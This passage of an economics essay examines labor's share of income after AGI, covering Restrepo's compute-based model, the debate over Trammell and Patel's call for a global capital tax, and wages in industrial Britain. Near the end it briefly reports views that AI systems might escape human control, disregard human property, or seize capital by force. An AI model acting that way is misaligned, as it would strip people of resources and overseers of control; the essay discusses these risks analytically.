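Land and energy cause a similar problem. People in the zone would need fields and fuel, and the AGI economy might outbid them. As Benzell puts the objection, anyone can go into the forest and make a knife, but a powerful AI may need the wood first. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails for wages alone when resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. If wages are 60 and rents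 5 before AGI, the two must add up to at least 65 afterwards, but rents could rise to 30 while wages fall to 35. Restrepo notes that people own the land just as they own their labor. That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would lose wages without receiving any of the rents.

### How fast labor's share could fall

In this model labor's share of output can't exceed *C*/(*Q* + *C*), the human part of the pooled total. Restrepo gauges *C* by the computing power of the human brain, which he puts at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. Eight billion people then amount to between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. He puts today's computers at 10^21 altogether and cites estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a possible long-run total of 10^54. (A *Fortune* article about the paper, by Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as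 the figure for all human brains combined, but it is the upper estimate for one.)

The figure for today's computers is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so together these chips can perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second.

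| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on labor's share, 10^15 per brain | Ceiling on labor's share, 10^18 per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 2 × 10^22 (AI chips sold by end of 2025) | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 8 × 10^24 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 8 × 10^27 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10^30 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |
| 10^54 (possible long-run total) | 8 × 10^−28 % | 8 × 10^−25 % |

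The ceiling on labor's share falls to one half when computers match the computing power of all human brains combined. That would take 400 times the compute of the chips sold by the end of 2025 on the low estimate of the brain's computing power, and 400,000 times on the high one. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the ceiling would reach one half in 2031 on the low estimate or 2037 on the high one, and would fall to 5 percent less than three years later. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, since spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If compute instead doubled every two years, the ceiling would reach one half in about 2043 or 2063.

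These dates are for a ceiling on labor's share of output that applies only once computers can do all bottleneck work. Labor's actual share is already far below that ceiling, partly because real economies contain buildings and other property that the model leaves out.

The brain may also be the wrong yardstick, because doing a person's work could take much less compute than imitating a brain. The newsletter writer caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that, on tasks current models can already do, half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work. That is about 5 × 10^14 operations per second per worker, slightly below the bottom of Restrepo's range. According to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Billions would be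 comparable to the number of human workers, although today's agents can't do most physical jobs.

Better algorithms lower labor's share without necessarily lowering wages. If every task needed a tenth as much compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, and each worker would be equivalent to a tenth as much compute. These two changes would offset each other, leaving the wage unchanged. But labor's share would fall as if the stock of compute had grown tenfold.

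### Gradual and sudden transitions

Restrepo describes two extreme paths to this economy. In a compute-bound transition, AI could do more tasks than there is compute for. Firms automate the least demanding tasks first. When they start automating a task, the people doing it leave gradually, and their wage falls along with the price of compute until they have all moved to other work. Their wage then rises until firms automate the next task. No wage jumps, and total wages rise throughout.

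In an algorithm-bound transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. People who do the remaining tasks become scarce and well paid. Once machines can do the last task open to a group of workers, the group's wage drops at once to the value of the compute that replaces their work. This happened to the nurses whose wage fell from 1 to 0.8. Their loss was small because nursing took more compute than farming. If nursing had needed 1 unit of compute and farming 4, nurses who could do nothing else would have fallen from 1 to 0.2. In a July 2025 draft, Restrepo called the earlier high wage a matter of luck, since it goes to whoever happens to do the work that researchers automate last.

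Workers on the compute-bound path need time and training to change jobs, which they would have. On the algorithm-bound path, they need something closer to insurance, because even workers whose wages are rising can't tell how long the rise will last.

Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the algorithm-bound case. He points out that construction workers on US data centers earn about $81,800 a year, 32 percent more than those on other projects, and that some electricians earn $260,000. This is weak evidence, because a building boom would raise builders' pay even if nobody expected to automate their work. The price of compute is a better indicator, because it can jump on the algorithm-bound path but only falls on the compute-bound one. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, as demand for coding agents grew. This fits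 an economy in which new abilities keep creating new uses for compute. But the shortage behind the price rise also delays some of those uses, so the real path probably mixes the two cases.

### Objections to the premises

Thompson and colleagues object that no amount of compute can replace some work, because people value it for being human. Spectators, for example, watch athletes to see a person struggle and achieve something. In the conference slides, Restrepo answers that sport and art compete with AI-made entertainment, and that it's hard to see something valued for cultural reasons as a bottleneck. Different cultures value different things, he says, and the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. He adds that even if everyone valued some art form infinitely, only a few people's wages would grow as a result. With that last reply he makes a good point about most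 people's pay but concedes the one about labor's share, which a few stars' earnings could hold up, as in Forethought's example.

But work that can't be automated keeps up labor's share only if spending on it grows as fast as the rest of the economy. Benzell gives the example of the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which a firstborn son's family pays five silver coins to a member of the priestly class. Religious law doesn't allow a machine to take the priest's place, but the price is fixed at five coins, so these payments would shrink to nothing as a fraction of a growing economy. Critics of similar models call a zero labor share a special case because it depends on how fast spending on human-only work grows.

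Thompson and colleagues also point out that output can grow forever even if machines can't do every task, as long as they can do some set of tasks whose expansion sustains that growth. This weaker definition of AGI makes the model's account of growth more plausible, but it doesn't by itself imply that labor's share vanishes.

The task equation implies that a person always adds something, but Fradkin doubts that anyone could add anything to a fully automated chip factory. A slow or unreliable worker could get in the way and reduce output. If so, the ceiling on wages in automated work would still hold, but actual pay could be far below it, and people would depend on supplementary jobs.

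Restrepo's results need only a large amount of compute, though the model assumes an unlimited amount. Compute equal to 100 times the human total would hold labor's share below 1 percent. If compute stopped growing when it equaled *C*, labor could keep up to half of output permanently. A limit on compute matters most if growth stops within a few hundred or a few hundred thousand times today's level. The assumption of unlimited compute may not hold, because progress in chips has slowed and algorithms have theoretical limits. By one measure that Thompson and colleagues cite, microprocessors' performance per dollar improved 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 and only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013.

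Cost could also delay the whole process. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that human labor would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Prices for language models have fallen much faster than that. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI measured a thirteenfold fall per year since 2023. These prices leave out the cost of fitting AI into a particular workplace, so adoption will lag behind them. Even so, they make a delay of several decades implausible for work done on a computer.

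Constant returns to scale may also fail. Rare earth minerals could limit growth however capable AGI is. The production function also combines how the economy makes things with what people want, which changes with income. Richer people spend a larger fraction of their money on health care, education and entertainment. They may also want fulfilling work for its own sake. If people prefer human workers in the categories where spending grows, labor's share could fall much more slowly than the table implies.

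Benzell gives a more than 90 percent chance that labor's share will fall by a very large amount within a century of AGI, but a less than 10 percent chance that it will fall below 1 percent. He gives about a 70 percent chance that the average real wage will be higher by then than it is now. Fradkin doubts that results about an infinite future tell us much about the next hundred years. The arithmetic doesn't support that doubt, because even if compute doubled only every two years, the ceiling on labor's share would fall below 1 percent in about 50 years on the high estimate of the brain's computing power. A case for a substantial labor share after a century therefore has to assume that people will keep spending on human-only work, or that compute will grow much more slowly than it has.

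### Whether anyone would be missed

Restrepo closes with a comparison that concerns the leverage people have from withholding work. He writes that the economy today would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed." In the July draft, he put this more strongly, writing that half the population could stop working and no one would notice.

The claim about the AGI world follows from the additive production function. If everyone stopped working, output would fall from *A* × (*Q* + *C*) to *A* × *Q*, and the fraction lost would be exactly labor's share. If half stopped, the loss would be half as large. In the example with 1,000 units of compute, output would fall from 208 to 204, or about 2%, if five of the ten nurses quit. With 10,000 units it would fall from 2,008 to 2,004, or about 0.2%. Labor's share therefore measures the power of a strike precisely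 in this economy, while the real wage gives no information about it, since the nurses earn 0.8 in both cases.

The claim about today is less exact. Under Restrepo's own assumption of constant returns, an economy without computers that lost a representative half of its workers would lose half its output, which would be catastrophic but short of collapse. Output collapses when everyone in an essential occupation stops working. If all the nurses quit and the farmers can't nurse, the economy in the example produces nothing. Air traffic controllers have this kind of power today, but AGI would remove it, because an employer could replace the workers in any occupation by paying for the compute.

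In the model, that replacement is instant. A real firm would need spare computers and the right machines on hand, so a sudden strike might still hurt for days or weeks. Workers' leverage could also rise before it disappears. On the algorithm-bound path, until machines can do the work in the last unautomated bottleneck, the workers there could halt the entire economy.

All of Restrepo's theorems concern what things are worth and how output divides between labor and compute. The model has no owners, voters or government, so it can't show whether people would be missed as customers, investors or citizens. Once labor's share is near zero, people's share of output depends on who owns the compute. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their profits belong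 to many shareholders, but Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, estimates that 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets, as Lichtenberg reports.

Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI firms might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the full value of what they add. The ceiling on wages would still hold, but the no-AGI-zone argument wouldn't, because it depends on competitive markets and on workers being free to leave with the resources they need.

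Restrepo mentions sharing the income from compute by paying everyone a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and spreading its returns widely.

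## The dispute over "Capital in the 22nd Century"

If nearly all income comes from machines, people have to live mainly on what they own or what governments give them. In December 2025 Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership would then become ever more unequal unless governments taxed capital worldwide. The title alludes to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing until a shock such as a war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

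### How automation would remove a check on inequality

As long as machines need workers, each new machine lowers the return on all the others. Trammell and Patel compare capital to water in a desert. The few people who own oases earn high incomes. But if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to everyone who uses water.

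The production functions used earlier give the same result. With one worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling the number of machines from 2 to 4 cuts the owners' total income from 0.22 to 0.16 and raises the wage from 0.44 to 0.64. With an elasticity of 2, the same doubling raises the owners' income from 3.4 to 6 and the wage from 2.4 to 3. Saving by the rich therefore reduces inequality when the elasticity is 0.5 and increases it when the elasticity is 2.

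Piketty believed that the world already resembled the second economy. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labor, at least in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already multiply without workers, each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries. This second argument has the advantage of not depending on a measurement of the elasticity.

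### How unequal incomes could become

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If 5 percent of people shared all income equally and everyone else had none, it would be 0.95. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
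| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public stock | Over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (illustrative) | 0.95 |

If all Americans kept their wealth in the same index fund, the income figure would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as capital's share approached 100 percent. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses don't help produce computers or robots. Company shares would gain much more in value than houses, and the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of public stock, while the bottom half own 1 percent. Ownership of startups is even more concentrated, because usually only large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

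Trammell and Patel offer 0.95 as an example of where inequality might settle if everyone then saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. They didn't derive it from a model. If the rich continued to save more or earn more, inequality would keep rising, and rapid growth would magnify small differences. If one family reinvests 90 percent of its returns and an equally rich family reinvests 80 percent, after a century the first is 1.6 times as rich as the second at a return of 5 percent a year, and 11 times as rich at 30 percent.

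Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. Over the past 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because imported equipment made their underused labor much more productive. Once labor adds little to output, each country's relative income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had.

### The case for a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, since governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. But capital could leave more easily, because a factory today needs workers, often skilled ones, while a robot factory could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space.

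Capital can leave a high-tax country faster when growth is rapid. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after one raises its tax, puts all new investment into the other. The low-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5 percent return, or about seven months at a 100 percent return. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to sanction, so Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global as well as highly progressive, though they call the hope of such coordination tenuous.

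They concede that the tax would slow growth, which in an automated economy depends on saving. A tax on large inheritances would do less damage, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Taxing land and other natural resources wouldn't slow growth or drive capital abroad, but it couldn't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income.

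### Whether capital's share could reach 100 percent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share but doubts that labor's share would fall to zero. Savers pay for new machines only if the return covers depreciation plus perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year to compensate them for waiting to consume. Once the return on one more machine falls below that level, capital stops accumulating. This analysis of the supply of and demand for capital gives three scenarios.

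| Scenario | Replacing labor with capital | Growth of capital per worker | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: historical | Difficult | Stops | 30–40% |
| B: transition | Easy | Stops at a much higher level | Perhaps 50–80% |
| C: zero labor share | Easy | Never stops | Approaches 100% |

Albrecht criticizes Trammell and Patel for going straight to Scenario C. That scenario requires the return on capital to stay above what savers require forever, however much capital accumulates. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this, and so could technological progress, because new chips make old ones obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require a 3 percent return, a machine has to earn about a third of its price every year.

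That threshold may not be hard to meet for machines that build other machines. A robot factory would meet it by producing its own value in less than three years. Obsolescence is also a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests. An old chip still does as much work as it did when new. It loses value only because a new chip does more for the same price, so each dollar of new investment buys more computing. Obsolescence threatens accumulation only if extra computing loses its usefulness as fast as it becomes cheaper.

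Extreme inequality doesn't require Scenario C. Suppose pay has a Gini coefficient of 0.42, the same as US incomes now, capital income has one of 0.75, the same as US wealth, and the same people are at the top of both. The overall Gini is then the average of the two, weighted by the shares of labor and capital. With a capital share of 70 percent, it would be 0.65, higher than South Africa's record. Scenario B matters more for workers' leverage, because workers who still earned 30 percent of income could do real damage by striking.

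### What a capital tax would do to workers

Albrecht's stronger objection is to the tax. If savers insist on a fixed after-tax return, they respond to a tax by building fewer machines until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset it. Workers then earn less because they have fewer machines to work with. A global tax stops owners from moving capital abroad, but they can still consume their money instead of investing it.

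In a Scenario B economy with an elasticity of 2, workers earn 5 and owners earn 20. A 10 percent tax on the owners' income eventually shrinks the stock of machines by 59 percent and lowers total wages to 3.6. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they end up with 4.5, which is 10 percent less than before. They still gain relative to owners, whose after-tax income falls from 20 to 8.3, so workers' share of all income rises from 20 to 35 percent. As long as savers' required return is fixed, the tax can't make workers better off in the long run at any elasticity, because the loss in wages is always at least as large as the revenue.

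In *Dos Capital*, a January 2026 newsletter post, Zvi Mowshowitz is puzzled by Albrecht's claim that redistribution doesn't help, since it obviously can reduce inequality. He suspects that Albrecht cares instead about workers' absolute consumption. The example shows how far that goal can diverge from reducing inequality.

Albrecht's objection is much weaker in Scenario C. The return on machines stays above what savers require no matter how many machines are built, so a moderate tax slows accumulation without stopping it. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the wage doesn't depend on the number of machines, so the tax can't lower it. Albrecht's case against the tax is therefore strongest for the transition, when most people would still live on wages.

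### Consumption, wealth and power

Mowshowitz reports that another economist, Tom Holden, replied that inequality matters in consumption rather than in wealth. Holden would tax what the rich consume, because taking their capital reduces investment. Trammell and Patel answered in a footnote and in an addition to the essay in January 2026. They agree that a consumption tax could equalize incomes after tax, and that a flat one, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But if the government can't commit to keeping the tax, the rich may postpone consumption until the rate falls. The tax also wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

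Holden's measure captures how well people live but leaves out the power that comes from directing investment. Someone who owned $100 billion of shares and spent $100 million a year would pay $20 million under a 20 percent consumption tax, or 0.02 percent of the fortune, and would keep nearly all the shareholder votes. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, Patel cited Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its wealth as dividends and spend them but prefers to have it build more data centers.

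Mowshowitz doubts that vast inequality is bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, with no aging or death for himself and his loved ones, even if other people owned galaxies. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify Google co-founder Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year.

Mowshowitz adds the condition that politics must be stable enough for people to enjoy their money in peace. He also grants that great wealth turns into power, and he quotes the investor Paul Graham, who can no longer claim that technology billionaires stay out of politics. This concession weakens his position considerably, because an income of $10 million a year is secure only if the people with power leave it alone. He agrees that once people without capital lose all leverage, anything they receive is charity,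 whether from a government or private donors.

### Comparing oneself with others

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, sees envy behind the worry about inequality. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone can have all the goods and services they want. He thinks people judge their lives by comparing them with other people's. When he first flew, at about age ten, it gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin, where many of his friends had never been on a plane. Now anyone can open Instagram and see people on private jets.

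Research on well-being gives only limited support to this view. In November 2025, Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Nature*, which Timothy Taylor summarizes in *Economic Inequality Does Not Cause Lower Subjective Ratings of Well-Being* (2026). The meta-analysis covered 168 studies with more than 11 million participants, nearly all from nationally representative samples. The team also repeated the analysis on Gallup surveys of more than two million people in over 150 countries.

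On average, people in more unequal places were no less happy or satisfied with life than people in more equal ones. The effect was practically zero whatever the quality of the study or the size of the area. Some studies did find worse mental health in unequal places, but small studies with large effects were more likely to have been published, and the association disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. However, inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high, with higher well-being where inflation was low, and with worse mental health in studies of people with lower average incomes.

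Sommet and Elliot (2022) had earlier reached a similar result for the United States in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*. They compared more than 13,000 survey responses with inequality in the respondents' counties and also followed several thousand people over time. The effects of inequality on happiness and health were equivalent to zero.

These studies test whether people are less happy in unequal places, not whether they mind being near the bottom. *Inequality and Social Rank* reports that a rise in income increases life satisfaction more in more equal countries, possibly because the same raise moves a person past more people when incomes are close together. The studies also cover only countries with Gini coefficients of 0.63 or less, so they can't rule out a different reaction at 0.95.

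Happiness is also a poor guide to leverage, since people can be content and powerless. The meta-analysis doesn't address whether very unequal societies stay stable enough to preserve property rights and democratic government, which a reader of *Dos Capital* described as the important question.

### Work that people pay for because a person does it

Ben Thompson also argues that anyone who expects envy to survive automation should expect people's desire for other people to survive too. He thinks listeners will still want human podcasters, and that cheap AI art will make human art more valuable. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services like these, which people value partly because a human was involved. It could include doctors who deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient but leave every other task to machines.

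In the interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a print by a person much more highly than one by AI. With 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks buyers of the single print were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, this kind of demand is hard to scale, because an artist who sells to thousands of people loses much of what made the work valuable.

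Trammell expects spending on human work to shrink as a share of the economy. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who predicts that people will soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead invented many other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. The prediction could still come true if people tire of machine-made goods faster than new ones appear. Computing has followed that pattern so far, since its share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

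Even then, who owns the wealth might matter more than people's tastes. If some rich people never tire of accumulating machines, they will save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. Labor's share will then depend on their spending, which goes almost entirely to capital. Imas replied that wealthy people usually accumulate for status and then spend, and that past industrialists built libraries, but Patel answered that they built them because they were going to die.

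### Whether a low labor share concentrates political power

A reader commenting on Trammell's Effective Altruism Forum post on wages granted that wages might rise after full automation, but worried that if labor's share became small, a few capital owners might gain political power and weaken the welfare state. The reader asked whether anyone had modeled this. Trammell replied that people have made the argument at least since Marx, but that more recent quantitative work, such as Joseph Stiglitz's, generally studies the effects of unequal wealth or income rather than of a high capital share. A high capital share need not make wealth or income unequal if ownership is widespread.

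Trammell guessed that most people's income would eventually come from investments or redistribution, even if wages stayed high. He added that automation might prompt so much redistribution that income inequality shrinks. One reason to tolerate inequality today is that high taxes discourage productive people from working, but they wouldn't discourage robots.

That reply shows why redistribution would cost less, but the reader asked whether those in power would still want it. Trammell and Patel address this in their essay, suggesting that real power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI may spread the ability to destroy widely, they suggest, for example by making it easier to engineer biological weapons. They hope societies can find a less dangerous way to give everyone a say. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product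 of work and now requires going to the gym, but they don't describe what the political equivalent would be.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason for optimism. Marx identified real pressures toward lower wages and concentrated capital, yet wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. LawAI credits these gains to liberal institutions such as property rights and democratic government. This precedent is reassuring only if those institutions can survive without the economic conditions in which they spread. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that superintelligence would inherently concentrate power, partly because human labor would soon be worthless and whoever could spend the most on computing would have the greatest cognitive abilities.

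### Whether people would keep what they own

All these arguments assume that people will own the machines. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expects people's share of capital to fall to about zero, along with their useful capacity for violence and their control over the state. A commenter under the essay who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper led by Kulveit, explains the reasoning. New technologies create new kinds of capital, and AI systems would be better than people at recognizing which are valuable. States also depend on people as officials, soldiers, voters and possible rebels, and that dependence would decline at roughly the same time as labor's share.

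The comment also rejects the idea that destructive power could protect democracy. Biological weapons kill people but do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If such threats did work, a large free population would be a danger that the state had reason to remove. This is a serious problem for Trammell and Patel's proposal, because a government would try to take away destructive power long before anyone could base a constitution on it.

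Trammell is less worried that ordinary investors will miss the valuable companies. In the interview with Patel, he said that private firms account for well under 20 percent of the market value of US companies, excluding tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Public listing lets ordinary investors buy shares, but it doesn't help people who have no savings to invest, and shareholders are protected only while someone enforces their claims.

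Critics' main doubt about long-term ownership is whether it would be enforced. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that AI systems might recognize property among themselves without respecting human claims, and that a well-aligned AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. A comment on *On Owning Galaxies* replies that companies are training AI to follow their specifications rather than to pursue the moral good. Such AI might well leave existing property alone. Ben Thompson considers it more realistic that such capable AI would escape human control than that it would keep obeying today's property law.

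Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which AI systems respect human property but own capital themselves. The systems might acquire this capital because competing firms let them manage more and more of the proceeds, or they might take it by force. People and AI would then both accumulate machines, but the AI economy would grow faster, so its share of all capital would approach 100 percent while the human economy stagnated.

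Inequality among people might fall in this case, because AI systems would own the fastest-growing fortunes. If AI systems owned all but 1 percent of capital and people shared that 1 percent equally, the Gini coefficient among people would be 0, but the human share of income would be about 1 percent. People could be comfortable and equal and still have almost no influence over investment. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within a country is the same whether AI or foreigners own the capital.

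### Permanent inequality and shares that people can't sell

The dispute resumed in 2026 over *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year account of a future in which the United States makes only good choices about AI. According to Growiec and colleagues, countries in the scenario cap the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend."

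The controversial part is the epilogue, which extends property rights into space. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, people receive claims to cosmic resources that they can sell. Those who were wealthy before AGI buy other people's galaxies, which leaves a permanent underclass that is rich by 2026 standards. The epilogue presents this as a tolerable drawback of an otherwise wonderful outcome.

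The reply's objection is that the stakes are years of life rather than luxury. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so their owner could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. This argument joins the absolute and relative views, because when total resources are fixed, a person with a smaller share also has less in absolute terms, and growth can't make up the difference. The argument matters only on enormous timescales, though, since even one galaxy would support an extremely long life.

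A more immediate objection is that people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze when AGI arrives have reason to grab as much as possible beforehand and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. The reply proposes allocating most resources later, in stages, and forbidding people to sell their shares. It cites Russia's voucher privatization in the 1990s, in which citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control within a decade.

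Growiec and colleagues reach the same conclusion about ownership on Earth. They expect physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, to earn nearly all income eventually, because software is easy to copy and hardware isn't. A tax on AI services would therefore lose its effect over time. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the hardware, would keep working and grow with the economy, but only if people couldn't sell or accumulate the stakes.

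Imas prefers ownership to a basic income because people who depend on a government check are at the mercy of whoever holds office, while shareholders have property rights. The main difficulty is choosing which shares to give people, since today's leading AI company might become worthless while an unknown robotics firm takes over. Patel's other guest, Trammell, noted that a government could raise money through a broad tax and buy shares for everyone, without seizing any particular company. The shares would replace wages as a source of income, but they would give people leverage over investment only if they carried votes and the owners voted together.

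## Workers and landowners in industrial Britain

While Britain was industrializing, economists already distinguished between the amount a class receives and its share of the total. Britain is also an early case in which historians can compare both measures with political change. Over the nineteenth century, workers gained political power and landowners lost it.

### Ricardo and Marx on relative wages

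Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817, third edition 1821), judged wages, rent and profit by their proportions of total output. In one example, laborers receive 25 of every 100 hats, coats and quarters of corn, landlords receive 25 and capitalists 50. Machinery then doubles output, and they receive 22, 22 and 56 of every 100. Laborers now have 44 items instead of 25, a gain of 76 percent, but Ricardo still concluded "that wages and rent had fallen and profits risen."

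This conclusion came from Ricardo's theory of value and had little to do with power. He measured the value of goods by the labor needed to make them. If the same labor makes twice as many coats, each coat is worth half as much, so 44 items are worth only as much as 22 were before. Ricardo also doubted that workers would keep the extra coats for long. Cheaper necessities would encourage population growth, and competition for jobs would then push wages back down.

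In *Wage Labour and Capital*, Marx treated labor's share as a question of power. He first gave it as lectures to a German workers' club in Brussels in 1847 and published it in a newspaper in 1849. Besides the money wage and the real wage, it defines a relative wage, which is labor's part of newly created value compared with capital's part. If rent is excluded, the relative wage rises and falls with labor's share.

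In one of Marx's examples, a day's pay falls from three shillings to two while the price of everything workers buy falls by two-thirds. Two shillings now buy what six used to, so the real wage has doubled. But the employer keeps an extra shilling, and Marx concludes that "the power of the capitalist class over the working class has grown." In another example, wages rise 5 percent and profits 30 percent, and Marx writes that the worker's material position has "improved, but at the cost of his social position." In *Value, Price and Profit* (1865), he applied the same reasoning to workers whose standard of living stays the same while profits rise.

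Marx had two arguments for this. The weaker is that a small house seems adequate until someone builds a palace next to it. This is a claim about how people feel, and the well-being research described earlier gives it little support. The stronger, which doesn't depend on envy, is that profits become new capital, and this lets its owners employ and command more people. But Marx also wrote that "capital perishes if it does not exploit labour-power," and that as capital grows, its owners need more workers and bid up their pay. As long as owners need workers, workers can threaten to strike even while their relative wage is falling.

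### Engels' pause

Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels published a famous account of the poverty of English workers in 1845. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named a period of British history after Engels because output per worker grew while real wages hardly rose.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The output figures are estimates by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. The wage figures come from Charles Feinstein's index, which divides manual workers' average earnings by the cost of living. Allen raised that index by 14 percent throughout to allow for the higher earnings of salaried and self-employed people. To find the shares, Allen multiplied the wage by the number of workers and the rent per acre by the area of farmland, and counted the rest of GDP as profit. Any error in the wage or output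 estimates therefore affects the profit figure.

On these figures, labor's share fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the mid-nineteenth, and returned to its old level by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent and stayed there. Calculating labor's share as wages divided by output per worker gives a similar result. If wages grow by a factor of 1.12 and output per worker by 1.46, labor's share should fall by 23 percent, for example from 60 to 46 percent.

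In Allen's explanation, capital could not easily replace workers. He puts the elasticity of substitution at only 0.2 in 1810, partly because each new industrial job also required housing and streets in a growing city. New techniques in effect multiplied the number of workers, so capital became scarce and its rate of return rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. Higher profits therefore led to more investment, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output.

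To see what caused the pause, Allen simulated the economy with some of its features removed. Wages did not pause in the simulation without population growth. When productivity grew only at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and inequality did not change. Allen set the model to match the factor shares of 1770 and 1860, so its fit in those years is not evidence for the model. Better evidence is that it also reproduces the timing of the changes in between and the rise in wages after 1860.

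If Allen is right, Marx described the first half of the century well and was wrong about what would follow. But the recovery happened because additional capital needed workers to operate it. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove this check on inequality, so the British recovery is no reason to expect another one afterward.

### Whether labor's share really fell

Other historians think wages grew faster. In Gregory Clark's series, they rise 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, which would eliminate the pause. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some respects and worse in others, and that even Clark's wages show a pause, though a milder one.

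Most wage series rely on daily pay, but nobody knows how many days a year people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) instead use the pay of workers hired by the year, and find that the older series understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Their series rises 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, but it describes people with steady work. In *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, they find that women who couldn't work long hours fell behind both men and women who worked full time.

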